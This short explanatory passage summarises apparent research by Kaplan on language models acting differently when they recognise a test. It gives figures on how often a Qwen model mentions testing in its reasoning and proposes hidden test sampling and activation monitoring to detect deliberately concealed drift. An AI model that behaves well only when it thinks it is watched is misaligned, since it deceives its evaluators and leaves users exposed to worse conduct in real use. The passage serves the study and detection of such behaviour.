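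A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it gives aligned answers 98% of the time on tests and 80% of the time in real use, more test questions only narrow the interval around 98%. Mentions of testing in a model's reasoning are a poor guide to whether its behaviour has changed in this way. In Kaplan's experiments, the original Qwen model mentioned testing in its reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. That rose to 75% after he put 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, yet its answers did not drift. To detect drift that a model hides on purpose, he suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and measuring the model's internal activity, but he did not try either on such a model.
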